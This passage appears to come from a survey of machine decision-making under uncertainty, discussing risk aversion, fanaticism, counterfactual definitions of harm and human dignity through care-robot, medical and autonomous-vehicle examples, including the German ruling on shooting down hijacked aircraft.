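Whether a machine should treat the two kinds of uncertainty alike is also disputed. LSE's *What ought to be our response to moral uncertainty* (2023) considers the argument that decision theory gives no reason to single out moral uncertainty, since averaging is often rational under uncertainty about both nature and society. It replies that risk analysts do distinguish between kinds of uncertainty, often treating chance in the world differently from gaps in knowledge. The more pressing problem with the formula is scale, because a designer who averages over theories has to choose the units, and in the table that choice determined what the robot did.

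### One scale for injuries and deaths

Scoring harms on a common scale causes unease even within a single theory. If an injury scores −10 and a death −100, and the machine adds up the scores of everyone affected, ten injuries are as bad as one death. If a death scores −1,000,000 instead, it takes 100,000 injuries to equal one death, but the machine will still let someone die to prevent more injuries than that.

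Defenders of a single scale point to everyday risks. Many people say they would not accept any chance of death, however small, for ten dollars, which conflicts with the continuity axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, even though doing so carries a small chance of death. A machine that put avoiding death above everything else would have to accept any other loss to make death even slightly less likely, so a delivery robot built this way could never justify a trip.

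This is a good reply to anyone who refuses to weigh small chances of death against lesser goods, but it does not answer the original worry about adding up different people's losses. Expected value requires one number for each outcome, but that number need not be a sum. A designer could let each further injury count for less, so that the total never reaches −50. No number of certain injuries would then be as bad as a certain death at −100, while a 1 per cent chance of death, at −1, would still be less bad than one certain injury. The drawback is that after a large accident, the machine would give almost no weight to preventing one more injury. The complaint about ten injuries is therefore mainly about value aggregation, and a designer can accept it and still average over probabilities.

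Another suggestion is to treat risk as one of several separate dimensions on which acts can be better or worse, as Martin Peterson does in *The Dimensions of Consequentialism*. In *Multi-Dimensional Consequentialism and Risk*, Andrić and Tanyi (2015) examine several major problems of one-dimensional consequentialism and argue that Peterson's proposal solves none of them. A machine that uses separate dimensions still has to choose an act, so its designers must decide how much extra risk a given benefit can justify.

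### Tiny probabilities of vast stakes

Suppose a machine can save 900 lives for certain or take a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a trillion. A trillion is far more than the number of people alive, but estimates of the harm of human extinction can include future generations. The gamble saves 1,000 lives in expectation, so a machine that maximises expected value would take it, even though it will almost certainly save nobody.

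Philosophers call the general view behind this verdict fanaticism. On this view, for any certain good and any probability, however small, there is some finite good so large that having that probability of getting it is better than having the certain good. Anyone who maximises expected value and sets no upper limit on value must accept this view.

The simplest solution is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, such as one in a million. The threshold is arbitrary, and it makes verdicts depend on how designers divide up the outcomes. A car would take account of a one-in-100,000 chance of a fatal crash. If its designers listed the crash separately for each of 1,000 equal stretches of road, each entry would have a probability of one in 100 million, and the car would ignore them all. Small risks also accumulate. If a fleet takes a million independent risks, each with a one-in-a-million chance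 of killing someone, the chance of at least one death is 63 per cent.

Setting an upper limit on total value also avoids fanaticism, but then rescuing one person counts for less because others are already safe. This is hard to accept, since the person benefits just as much.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also adapts a direct argument for a form of fanaticism from Kacper Kowalczyk. Suppose there are two options affecting a very large number of people, n. The first gives a benefit to exactly one of them, chosen at random. The second has a 1/n chance of giving everyone a slightly larger benefit, and otherwise gives nobody anything. Each person has a 1/n chance of benefiting either way, but the benefit is larger under the second option, so that option gives everyone a better prospect. It therefore seems better, even though it replaces a certain benefit to one person with a chance of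 benefiting anyone that shrinks towards zero as n grows.

In the St Petersburg game, by contrast, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins 2 units of value if that is the first toss, 4 if it is the second, 8 if it is the third and so on. The expected winnings are 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite, but every actual win is finite. A machine that maximised expected value would therefore prefer the game to each of its possible results, and would give up whatever it won to play again. It would also sometimes give up value to avoid information, which is odd for an agent that is supposed to be rational.

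The philosophical question remains open, but engineers have a reason for caution whatever the answer. If the chance in the opening example is 0.9 in a billion instead of one in a billion, the gamble has only the same expected value as the certain rescue, and at any lower chance it has less. Nobody can estimate such a probability to within 10 per cent. A machine that always maximises expected value would therefore base such choices on its least reliable numbers.

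### Risk aversion and maximin

A person can refuse the coin toss between ten lives and none without being mistaken about the value of a life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) illustrates this with two coffee drinkers who each prefer one cup for certain to a toss between two cups and none. One drinker cannot tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but cares a great deal about being sure of one. Expected utility theory represents both attitudes by giving the second cup less utility than the first, which misdescribes the drinker who would enjoy both cups equally.

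Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility (2013) keeps them apart. It starts from the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. With outcomes ordered from worst (v₁) to best (vₙ), the formula is

REU = v₁ + Σ r(pᵢ + … + pₙ) × (vᵢ − vᵢ₋₁), for i from 2 to n.

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², uncertain good results count for less. The coin toss between saving ten lives and none is then worth 0 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, so the robot chooses to save four people for certain.

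The best-known evidence for such attitudes is a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais. Someone will draw one of a hundred tickets, and the prizes are in dollars:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe A | 1 million | 1 million | 0 |
| Risky A | 0 | 5 million | 0 |
| Safe B | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| Risky B | 0 | 5 million | 1 million |

Most people prefer Safe A to Risky A, but Risky B to Safe B. Under expected utility theory, no utilities fit both preferences. If winning nothing has utility 0, preferring Safe A requires 0.11 × u(1 million) to exceed 0.10 × u(5 million), and preferring Risky B requires the opposite. Buchak's rule with the risk function r(p) = p² fits both preferences whenever five million dollars has between 1.21 and 2.99 times the utility of one million.

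A defender of expected utility can say that ticket 1 brings regret under Risky B, because the chooser gave up a certain million, and that the regret belongs in the description of the outcome. This defence works only if there are limits on what a description may include, since otherwise it could be used to excuse any choice. Defenders can also argue that the Allais preferences break the independence axiom and lead to unstable plans. Once the chooser learns that the ticket is one of the first eleven, the choice in both A and B is between a certain million and a ten-in-eleven chance of five million. Someone who planned to gamble in A and play safe in B must then abandon one of the plans or treat identical choices differently. Critics of the Allais preferences add that people who hold them will sometimes refuse free information, whereas an expected-utility maximiser never has reason to.

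Instability over time is a real drawback for a machine that plans long sequences of actions, but it does not show that the machine should be neutral about risk when it decides about other people's lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a government that can either reduce air pollution, adding six months to the average life, or prevent fatal traffic accidents, adding three months. Sufficiently risk-averse citizens may prefer to prevent the accidents, because each one is a catastrophe for its victim. Buchak holds that a decision-maker should evaluate effects on a person by that person's own attitude to risk, where it is known. Luc Bovens thinks that someone who decides for another person may reasonably be more cautious than that person would be.

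Maximin takes caution to the extreme. Buchak's formula reduces to it when r(p) is 0 for every probability below 1. Maximin's practical attraction is that it needs only an ordinal ranking of outcomes and no probabilities, so it suits a designer who knows almost nothing about how likely the outcomes are.

Maximin is a poor guide when more is known about the probabilities. The care robot's worst result is −2 if it goes in and −31 if it stays out, so under maximin it would go in after every thud, even if the chance of a fall were one in a million. Leonid Hurwicz proposed a milder rule that averages the best and worst outcomes, weighted by the decision-maker's optimism. This rule also ignores the outcomes in between, and unlike maximin it needs cardinal values.

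### When the probabilities are unknown

Some people who accept known risks avoid unknown ones. Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 90 balls, 30 of them red and the rest black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, and most would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities is consistent with both choices, because if red is more likely than black, then "red or yellow" is more likely than "black or yellow". People seem to prefer the bets whose chances they know, which are 1/3 for red and 2/3 for "black or yellow". Economists call the lack of precise probabilities ambiguity.

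Two events can differ in ambiguity even when the best estimates of their probabilities are equal. A gambler may know that the players in one tennis match are evenly matched and know nothing about the players in another. She has reason to put the chances at one half in both cases, but it seems reasonable to bet only on the match she knows about.

Several rules handle ambiguity by using a range of probabilities. One values each option at its lowest expected value across the range. For bets on the urn that pay 1 or nothing, these are 1/3 for red, 0 for black, 1/3 for "red or yellow" and 2/3 for "black or yellow", which reproduces the common choices. Another rule averages the lowest and highest expected values. A third averages the lowest expected value with the expected value under the best estimate of the probabilities, giving the latter more weight the more confident the decision-maker is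 in that estimate.

The example of the care robot in an unfamiliar flat shows how much the choice of rule matters. As before, the probability of a fall is between 0.02 and 0.3, with a best estimate of 0.05. Going in has a value of −2 under every rule.

| Rule | Value of staying out | The robot |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value at the best estimate | −1.55 | stays out |
| Buchak's rule with r(p) = p², at the best estimate | −3.02 | goes in |
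| Maximin | −31 | goes in |
| Lowest expected value in the range | −9.3 | goes in |
| Lowest and highest expected values, weighted equally | −4.96 | goes in |
| Best estimate weighted 95 per cent, lowest expected value 5 per cent | −1.94 | stays out |

Most of the cautious rules send the robot in because they protect the woman against the worse of the two errors, but they can also make it intrusive. If the robot compares options by their lowest expected value, the result depends on where the designers set the end of the probability range. When a designer knows nothing and allows any probability from 0 to 1, the rule gives the same result as maximin. A robot using this rule would enter the bathroom most readily in its first weeks, when the woman knows it least. Miriam Schoenfield doubts that there are good practical reasons to avoid ambiguity. In the robot's case, it is often better to narrow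 the range by learning how often thuds in this flat turn out to be falls.

### How much uncertainty to accept

Learning more takes resources, so someone must decide when a machine has enough information. Lundgren (2021), in *Ethical machine decisions and the input-selection problem*, argues that this decision is a moral one. He criticises what he calls the standard approach, the conventional division of labour that leaves uncertainty to decision theory. He names Geoff Keeling as a defender, citing an article on self-driving cars that recommends maximising expected utility, but notes that Keeling seems to have taken a different view since.

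Lundgren's main example is the speed of a self-driving car. How fast it should go depends on how reliably it can tell a pedestrian from a tree or a dog and avoid the pedestrian in time. To set the speed, somebody must decide how certain it has to be that the car will not hit anyone. Lundgren considers this a moral question about the particular situation, and thinks nobody can answer it by first working out what the car should do if all the facts were known.

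An expected-value theorist can answer that speeds are options like any others, each with a probability of killing someone and a benefit in time saved, and that the acceptable uncertainty is whatever the best option carries. The same reasoning applies to deciding whether to gather more information. If the probability that a thud is a fall is 0.1, the care robot's best choice without a floor sensor is worth −2 per thud. With a perfect sensor, it would go in only after real falls, which averages −0.2 per thud, so the sensor is worth 1.8 per thud. This easily justifies a pressure mat, but not a permanent bathroom camera, which imposes an indignity of −2 at every shower.

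This answer works for the scores, but it relies on moral decisions that Lundgren's opponents wanted to settle beforehand. He asks whether people have a right not to be exposed to risk, and whether risks and rewards have to be distributed fairly. Neither question arises in an idealised case where everyone knows who will be hurt. The choice between expected value and a more cautious rule doesn't arise there either, even though it determined what the robot did in the strange flat.

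Missing information is an even harder problem for the expected-value theorist. Lundgren imagines a machine with a perfect moral theory in a world where three factors matter, but its sensors can detect only two. However well it reasons, it will treat two situations as equal when they differ only in the third factor. His real example is the collision in Arizona in which an automated test car killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone. The software also classified the pedestrian in turn as a vehicle, "other" and a bicycle, and did not determine that she was in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before the accident.

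A designer can set aside some probability for "something else", but no calculation can determine that probability or how bad the something else would be. The usual protection is a safety margin, such as driving more slowly than the known risks require whenever the classification keeps changing. The size of the margin determines how much danger pedestrians face to save the passengers time.

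## Harm that may or may not happen

To set a safety margin, designers need a measure of the harm it prevents. In the examples so far, harm was a score, such as −30 for forty minutes on the bathroom floor. But people disagree about what makes something a harm, and when outcomes are uncertain, different definitions can favour different options, even if only one person is affected.

### Three definitions

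Harm can mean being in a bad state, such as pain or disability. It can also mean a loss, which leaves a person worse off than before. The counterfactual definition says that a person is harmed if they are worse off than they would otherwise have been. Suppose the care robot sets daily exercises for the woman, who has a bad hip, and measures her progress by how far she can walk. Anything under 100 metres counts as a disability. Each row of the table is a harm under only one of the three definitions.

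| Distance before | Distance after the exercises | Distance without the exercises | A harm only if harm means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 80 m | 60 m | being in a bad state |
| 400 m | 300 m | 200 m | being worse off than before |
| 300 m | 400 m | 500 m | being worse off than otherwise |

In the top row, the exercises help, but she is still disabled. In the middle row, they slow her decline. In the bottom row, she improves, but less than she would have without them. Only the counterfactual definition isolates the effect of the exercises, which is the information the robot needs when choosing them.

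Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) adopt this definition in *Counterfactual harm* and criticise the other two. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman holds that one harms people by causing them conditions such as pain, disease or disability. Richens and colleagues object that testing whether someone caused a condition relies on counterfactuals anyway, and that her definition misses some harms, such as when a thief takes half of a lottery winner's jackpot but leaves the winner rich. Matthew Hanser defines harm as losing some amount of a basic good, and adds that being kept from gaining one is a higher-level harm. Richens and colleagues object that this definition does not distinguish a death caused by a doctor from one caused by a disease.

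The counterfactual definition needs a default, meaning the option that would otherwise have been taken. If Alice keeps her golf clubs instead of giving them to Bob, she has not harmed him, because nobody expected a gift. If she works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is to hand them over, so keeping them harms him.

### Expected harm

The expected harm of an option a, compared with a default d, is

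H(a) = Σ P(s) × max(0, v(d, s) − v(a, s)),

where the sum runs over the possible situations s, and v(a, s) is how well the person fares if the machine takes a in situation s. Because of the maximum, only situations in which she ends up worse off than under the default add to the total. Without it, the formula would give the expected loss of utility, in which gains in some situations cancel losses in others.

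Suppose the robot at the bathroom door stays outside by default. There is a 0.9 probability that the woman has not fallen, in which case going in leaves her 2 points worse off. If she has fallen, going in leaves her 29 points better off. The expected harm of going in is therefore 1.8 and the expected benefit 2.9. The difference of 1.1 is also the difference between the expected values of the two options, −2 and −3.1. Richens and colleagues prove that an option's expected utility always exceeds the default's by its expected benefit minus its expected harm. A machine that maximises expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra expected harm if the expected benefit increases by slightly more.

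To prevent this, Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the expected harm from the expected utility, and call λ the agent's harm aversion. If λ is 1, the expected benefit of an action must be at least twice its expected harm. Going in has an expected benefit of 2.9, which is less than twice its expected harm of 1.8, so the robot stays outside. But if its default is to go in, then staying out has an expected harm of 2.9 and an expected benefit of only 1.8, and the robot goes in however harm-averse it is. The robot's action here therefore depends on the choice of default, which Richens and colleagues leave to whoever applies the definition.

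### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Expected harm matters even when expected utilities are equal. In Richens and colleagues' main example, half of all patients with a disease die if untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent through an allergic reaction. If the allergy is independent of whether a patient would have died untreated, patients divide as follows.

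| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would live with or without treatment | 50% | 40% |
| Live only because of the treatment | 30% | 40% |
| Die only because of the treatment | 0% | 10% |
| Would die with or without treatment | 20% | 10% |

Both treatments have an 80 per cent survival rate. With no treatment as the default, and survival valued at 1 and death at 0, the expected harm is 0 for Treatment 1 and 0.1 for Treatment 2. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically favour Treatment 1.

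A patient may see no reason to share this preference, since her chance of survival is the same either way. The argument for Treatment 1 must be that it is worse for a doctor to cause a death than to fail to prevent one. Someone who rejects that distinction has no reason to count harm separately here.

Risk aversion would not explain the preference either, because the two treatments give the same chances of the same results. Another example from Richens and colleagues shows how risk aversion differs from harm aversion. An AI assistant manages an investment with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. It can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds a certain $10, or cancel the investment and return $80. A risk-averse assistant, which subtracts a multiple of the variance from the expected return, never makes the trade. It enlarges the investment if it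 is only mildly risk-averse, and otherwise cancels it to remove a market risk that it did not create. A harm-averse assistant whose default is to leave the investment alone makes the trade if its harm aversion, λ, is above about 12. Below that, it still multiplies the investment by 20, the most it can.

### Objectives that ignore counterfactuals

A designer might try to avoid counterfactuals by training a machine on feedback that penalises deaths after Treatment 2 more than deaths after Treatment 1. Richens and colleagues call an objective factual if it depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome. They call an action strictly harmful if some other action has at least as high an expected utility and a lower expected harm.

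They prove that no factual objective is safe everywhere. For each one, the link between actions and outcomes could change so that a machine maximising that objective would choose a strictly harmful action, even after retraining. The proof requires only that the person's preferences depend to some extent on outcomes and that the machine has at least two actions besides the default.

For example, suppose that in another hospital Treatment 1 causes the fatal allergy and Treatment 2 fails to work in some patients, while both survival rates stay at 80 per cent. The penalty on deaths after Treatment 2 would then make the machine prefer Treatment 1, even though Treatment 1 is now the one that kills patients. The theorem does not show that such a change is likely, and a designer who noticed it could rewrite the penalty. Richens and colleagues' own objective is never strictly harmful, but a machine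 needs a correct causal model of its new surroundings to calculate it.

They also applied their rule to the dose of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a statistical model fitted to data from randomised trials. The model predicts how much a given daily dose reduces a patient's symptoms, and the default is no drug. The dose with the best average effect was 19.3 mg a day. With a harm aversion of 100, which they consider reasonable for medicine, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Near 19.3 mg, raising the dose adds little benefit but much expected harm. A slightly lower dose could halve the expected harm with 0.2 per cent less effect, and a still lower one could cut it by 90 per cent with 2 per cent less effect. These results come from a model in which the only harm is worse symptoms, so they leave out side effects.

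### Default outcomes and competing causes

Treatment 2 kills 20 per cent of patients, but its expected harm is only 0.1, because the disease would have killed half of them anyway. This result seems wrong to many people. In a similar example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him, so the heart attack left him no worse off, yet it surely harmed him.

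Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, therefore replace the default action with a default level of well-being. An event harms someone if the outcome is below that level and the event caused this outcome rather than a better one. To test for causation, they suppose the event did not happen but keep certain other facts as they were. The cannonball did not kill Batman. If we keep that fact and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death.

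In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) measure harm as the gap between the actual outcome and either the default or the better alternative, whichever is lower. If a waiter can expect a $20 tip but the customer has only $5 and leaves $1, the harm is $4. They also compare each treatment with every alternative. With recovery as the default, Treatment 1 harms the 16 per cent of patients who die after it but would have survived Treatment 2. The harm of withholding treatment can be calculated in the same way.

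| | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who die | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Patients harmed, default of no treatment (Richens and colleagues) | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Patients harmed, default of recovery (Beckers and colleagues) | 46% | 16% | 20% |

Beckers and colleagues object that under Richens and colleagues' measure, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. This is true, but the full rule also counts benefits. It would rank no treatment above Treatment 2 only if λ were above 3, and would never rank no treatment above Treatment 1.

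Under uncertainty, the choice of default level can reverse a decision based on expected harm. Suppose medication keeps a patient stable, at a value of 0.5, while surgery has a 99 per cent chance of a cure, worth 1, and a 1 per cent chance of death, worth 0. Surgery has the higher expected utility, 0.99 compared with 0.5. If the default is full health, surgery also has the lower expected harm, 0.01 compared with 0.5. But if the patient has got used to the medication and the default is 0.5, the medication causes no harm and surgery has an expected harm of 0.005. Beckers and colleagues find it reasonable not to risk a bad outcome when a good enough one is guaranteed.

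However, a machine that only minimised expected harm would refuse the surgery even at a one-in-a-million chance of death, since it would give no weight to any improvement above the default. Richens and colleagues' rule is less extreme. With the medication as the default and λ at 10, it recommends surgery if the chance of death is below about 8 per cent.

Beckers and colleagues also allow the machine to replace probabilities with weights. In their example, a driverless car that keeps to the speed limit has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash, and driving 20 per cent slower halves that chance. They assign a crash a utility so low that the slower speed minimises expected harm, but suppose that most people prefer the faster car. Giving the tiny probabilities a weight of zero reproduces this preference. Such a weighting may describe how people think about familiar risks, but it does not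 justify programming a car to ignore them.

Richens and colleagues reply that holding facts fixed can make a harmless choice count as harm. A soldier is drowning in a river watched by two enemy sharpshooters. One will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have saved the soldier, so the officer counts as having harmed him, even though no rescue could have succeeded. Richens and colleagues handle competing causes by letting the analyst exclude particular causal paths. This gives the right answer in both stories, but the analyst must already know that answer to choose which paths to exclude.

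### What a trial cannot measure

No patient both takes a treatment and goes without it, so a trial cannot show whether a patient who died would otherwise have lived. Given the survival rates in the example, Treatment 2 could harm anywhere from 0 to 20 per cent of patients. The 10 per cent figure comes from assuming independence.

In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and Shi (2026) train a program to choose a series of treatments and penalize it for the harm rate, the share of patients who do worse than they would under a reference treatment. In their example with four patients and two stages of treatment, surgery at both stages gives the highest total outcome, 30, but an average harm rate of one half. Replacing the second operation with medication lowers the total to 29 and the average harm rate to one quarter.

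To estimate the harm rate, Li and colleagues assume a correlation between a patient's results under the two treatments, which no data can confirm. Suppose surgery is better by 1 point on average and results under each treatment have a standard deviation of 2 points. Their formula for normally distributed results then gives a harm rate of 36 per cent if the correlation is 0, but 13 per cent if it is 0.9. They recommend trying a range of correlations, which acknowledges the uncertainty but may leave the machine without a clear choice.

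Data can determine the average of some counterfactual penalties. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) considers a judge who can release, supervise or detain an arrestee. A penalty for a crime that a stricter decision would have prevented depends on what happens under both the actual decision and the stricter one, so data cannot determine its average. But a penalty for detaining someone who would have committed no crime if released depends only on what happens after release, so it can be included in an objective that can be estimated from data.

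Other researchers use counterfactual harm to limit or examine AI systems. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) aims to keep expected harm below a chosen bound. Harm here means that an expert who would have been right alone does worse with the system's help. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) investigates how far observers can use an AI system's behaviour to infer the harm that the system expects its decisions to cause.

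In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) would rather give up the counterfactual definition of harm. They imagine three options for tuberculosis and rank the possible outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

| Option | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 (probability 1/6) or 4 (probability 5/6) |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 (probability 1/2) or 5 (probability 1/2) |
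| Weak antibiotics | 3 (probability 5/6) or 6 (probability 1/6) |

At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. But at least two thirds do better on no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who switched whenever the change helped at least as many patients as it harmed could go from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and then back to no treatment.

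The circle arises because this doctor ignores how much better or worse off patients are and changes the default at each step. Richens and colleagues' rule uses one fixed default and gives each treatment a single number, so it cannot produce a circle. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to call a treatment harmful if its expected utility is lower than that of the standard treatment. Trials can estimate this difference, and the resulting rankings are consistent. But this definition does not distinguish Treatment 1 from Treatment 2, so only someone who thinks the cause of a death makes no moral difference can accept it.

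### A risk that comes to nothing

Suppose a doctor gives a patient an antibiotic without checking her allergy record. Given what the doctor knows, the chance of a severe reaction is 2 per cent, but the patient recovers without one and never learns of the danger. She is no worse off than if the doctor had checked.

Her life went exactly as it would have gone without the exposure. Fear would have been a harm, but she felt none. Since she was never allergic, the 2 per cent reflects the doctor's ignorance more than anything about her. One might still say that the exposure itself harmed her, because it gave her a worse prospect and people pay to avoid such prospects.

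Listing exposure to a risk as a harm can also lead to double counting. If a reaction has a value of −100 and a 2% chance of happening, the expected value of the risk is −2. A machine that also subtracted 2 for the exposure, whether or not the reaction happened, would score the same risk at −4.

It is more plausible that the doctor wronged the patient without harming her, as someone can wrong another person by secretly reading their diary. Almost anything we do puts somebody at some risk, so we need to know which risks wrong people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Hansson's 2003 principle that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if and only if it belongs to an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Driving carefully past her house can meet this condition because she benefits from roads too, but skipping the allergy check to save a few seconds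 does not. The principle separates acceptable from unacceptable risks, but it does not provide a number for a valuation function.

If the doctor's luck does not cancel the wrong, there is an argument against expected utility theory itself:

1. In expected utility theory, the value of an outcome does not depend on its probability or on what else might have happened.
2. A careless doctor and a careful one can bring about the same outcome, in which the patient recovers.
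3. The theory must therefore give both results the same value.
4. The careless treatment was morally worse even in hindsight, because the doctor disregarded the patient's safety or violated her rights.
5. What made it worse was the probability of a reaction that never happened.
6. So the moral value of an outcome is not independent of the probabilities, as expected utility theory requires.

A consequentialist can reject step 4. On this view, the careless treatment had a lower expected value beforehand, and that is enough to condemn the choice and blame the doctor. There is nothing further to regret once the patient is safe. But if the patient found out a year later, most people would think the doctor owed her an apology, which is hard to explain if nothing about the episode was bad for her or wronged her.

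Another reply is to reject step 2 by counting the recklessness as part of the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Stefánsson and Bradley, who apply expected utility theory to outcomes that include facts about objective chances. "She recovered" and "she recovered after being in danger" are then different outcomes and can have different utilities.

However, an act can be reckless even if the objective chance of harm was zero. The patient's allergy status was settled before the doctor arrived, so the objective chance of a reaction may have been zero. The doctor was still reckless given the evidence, so the description of the outcome would have to include that evidence as well. Designers could then no longer score "she recovers" once and reuse the score, because recovery after a 2 per cent risk and after a 1 per cent risk would be separate outcomes with separate values. This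 reply also needs limits on what a description may include, as the appeal to regret in Allais's puzzle did.

In a machine, it is simpler to treat recklessness as a moral factor of the option:

V(a) = Σ P(o | a) × v(o) − w × R(a),

where R(a) measures how reckless the option is and w how much that matters. The outcomes keep their ordinary values, but the total is no longer an expected value. R(a) also cannot just be the probability of harm, because a surgeon who accepts a 2 per cent risk of death to save a patient's life is not reckless, while a doctor who accepts it to save a few seconds is.

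## Human dignity as a factor in the valuation

Recklessness belongs to an option rather than to its outcomes, and the same may be true of a violation of human dignity. The care robot's score of −2 for seeing the woman undressed treats dignity as an amount, like pain, but Immanuel Kant meant something different by dignity. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he writes that a thing has a price if something equivalent can replace it, and dignity if it is above all price and so has no equivalent. A typist's labour has a price because an employer can replace it with another typist's, but the typist herself has dignity, which Kant traces to her capacity to act on moral principles. A related rule in the same book requires us never to treat people merely as means, but always also as ends. Bus passengers use the driver as a means, but not merely as a means if they respect the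 terms on which the driver agreed to work.

Dignity in this sense differs from welfare, which is how well a person's life goes. A nurse who photographs an unconscious patient as a joke, then deletes the picture before anyone else sees it, wrongs him even though his reputation is unharmed and his welfare may be too. People are owed respect because they have dignity. The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006), on shooting down hijacked aircraft, holds that nobody can lose their dignity, whatever their mental state or achievements, but that others can violate their right to respect. The patient therefore has as much dignity as the nurse, even while unconscious.

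The indignity at the bathroom door is mostly embarrassment and lost privacy. The woman could say how much pain she would accept to avoid it, so a designer can score it as equivalent to that amount of pain. She could also agree in advance to let the robot in. Designers who list "dignity" as a moral factor have to decide which of the two senses they mean.

### Outcome, act or reasons

Suppose a driverless delivery van loses its brakes on a hill above a bus stop where five people are waiting. In one version, the van hits a cyclist its sensors missed, and the collision slows it enough for the five to get out of the way. In the other, the software steers into the cyclist to slow the van. Either way, the cyclist dies of the same injuries and the five live.

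If a violation of dignity were a feature of the outcome, either both versions would contain one or neither would, but most people would say that only the deliberate collision does. A designer could split the outcome into "killed by accident" and "killed as a means" and score the second lower. But a machine that tried to minimize such outcomes would use one person as a means if that stopped somebody else from using two people this way.

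The violation more plausibly lies in the act of steering into the cyclist, but the steering movement could be the same if the van swerved into a side street to avoid the five and she happened to be riding there. Her role in the plan would differ, because that swerve would have saved the five just as well if she had stayed at home. A machine can test for this difference without having motives, since its planner can delete the cyclist from its model and check whether the plan still saves the five. If it doesn't, the plan uses her. Lindner and colleagues' principle against instrumental harm makes the same distinction.

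A choice can violate dignity because of the reasons for it, even when it uses nobody as a means. Suppose a self-driving car must hit one of two pedestrians and chooses the poorer one because her family could claim less for lost earnings. Her death serves no purpose, but the choice is still objectionable because it puts a price on both pedestrians. Whether a choice violates dignity therefore depends on both the option and the reasons for choosing it, so a score for the outcome alone cannot capture the violation.

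### The hijacked aircraft

The German law at issue followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 and an incident in January 2003, when an armed man circled over Frankfurt in a hijacked aircraft and threatened to crash it into the European Central Bank. He was confused and acting alone, and he landed once he got what he asked for. Section 14(3) of the Aviation Security Act of 2005 allowed the defence minister to order the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft if the circumstances showed that somebody meant to use it to kill people and nothing else could prevent this. The forces first had to warn the aircraft, try to divert it and fire warning shots.

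Six people who often flew challenged the law, and the court declared it void. It held that the constitution does not let the armed forces use military weapons when they help with a disaster or grave accident. It also held that killing the passengers and crew would violate their right to life and their dignity. In the court's view, the state would be treating the people on board as objects, as the hijackers already do. The state alone would decide whether they live, and it would kill them to save others, while they could neither escape nor influence the decision.

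This position can lead to many more deaths. Suppose an aircraft with 100 innocent people on board is heading for a stadium, where it will kill 1,000 more. If the air force does nothing, 1,100 people die. If it shoots the aircraft down, only the 100 on board die, and they lose only a few minutes of life. Any valuation function that adds up deaths ranks shooting above doing nothing, yet the ruling forbids parliament to authorise the shooting.

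The court considered several defences of the law. It called the idea that passengers consent by boarding "an entirely preposterous fiction". It rejected the argument that they are doomed anyway, since the constitution protects every life equally, however short the time left. It also held that regarding the passengers as part of the weapon denies that they are human beings. The court left open whether citizens ever have a duty to sacrifice themselves for the community, since the law did not concern attacks aimed at destroying the state.

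The defenders' best argument was that the state must also protect the people on the ground. The court agreed, but held that the state may do so only by means that the constitution allows. This answer works only if the ban on killing innocent people limits what the state may do to save others. If the state instead had to minimize violations of dignity, the people in the stadium would count as well, and the number of people on each side would matter again.

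The judges describe the passengers as killed "as a means to save others", but the deletion test gives a different result. A missile would stop the aircraft just as well if the seats were empty, so the passengers' deaths contribute nothing to the rescue. The court's idea of treating people as objects must therefore cover more than using them as a means. Lepsius, in a commentary on the ruling, describes the forbidden act as deliberately causing the death of innocent people. This description fits the case but is harder to program, because a planner cannot detect such an act by removing a person from its model. It also leaves open whether a van kills the cyclist deliberately if it swerves into the side street after detecting her there.

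Uncertainty strengthened the case against the law. An association of pilots told the court that, even in ideal weather, information about a suspicious aircraft is vague at best, because fighter jets can get only so close to it. The hijackers' aims can usually only be guessed until the end, so the minister might give the order too early. Representatives of cabin crews added that communication between cabin, cockpit and ground is error-prone, while the situation on board can change within seconds. The passengers might also do something that makes shooting down the plane unnecessary. The court concluded that the state could not deliberately kill innocent people under such a law, "especially when such uncertainties exist". Better information would therefore have removed one objection to the law but not the main one.

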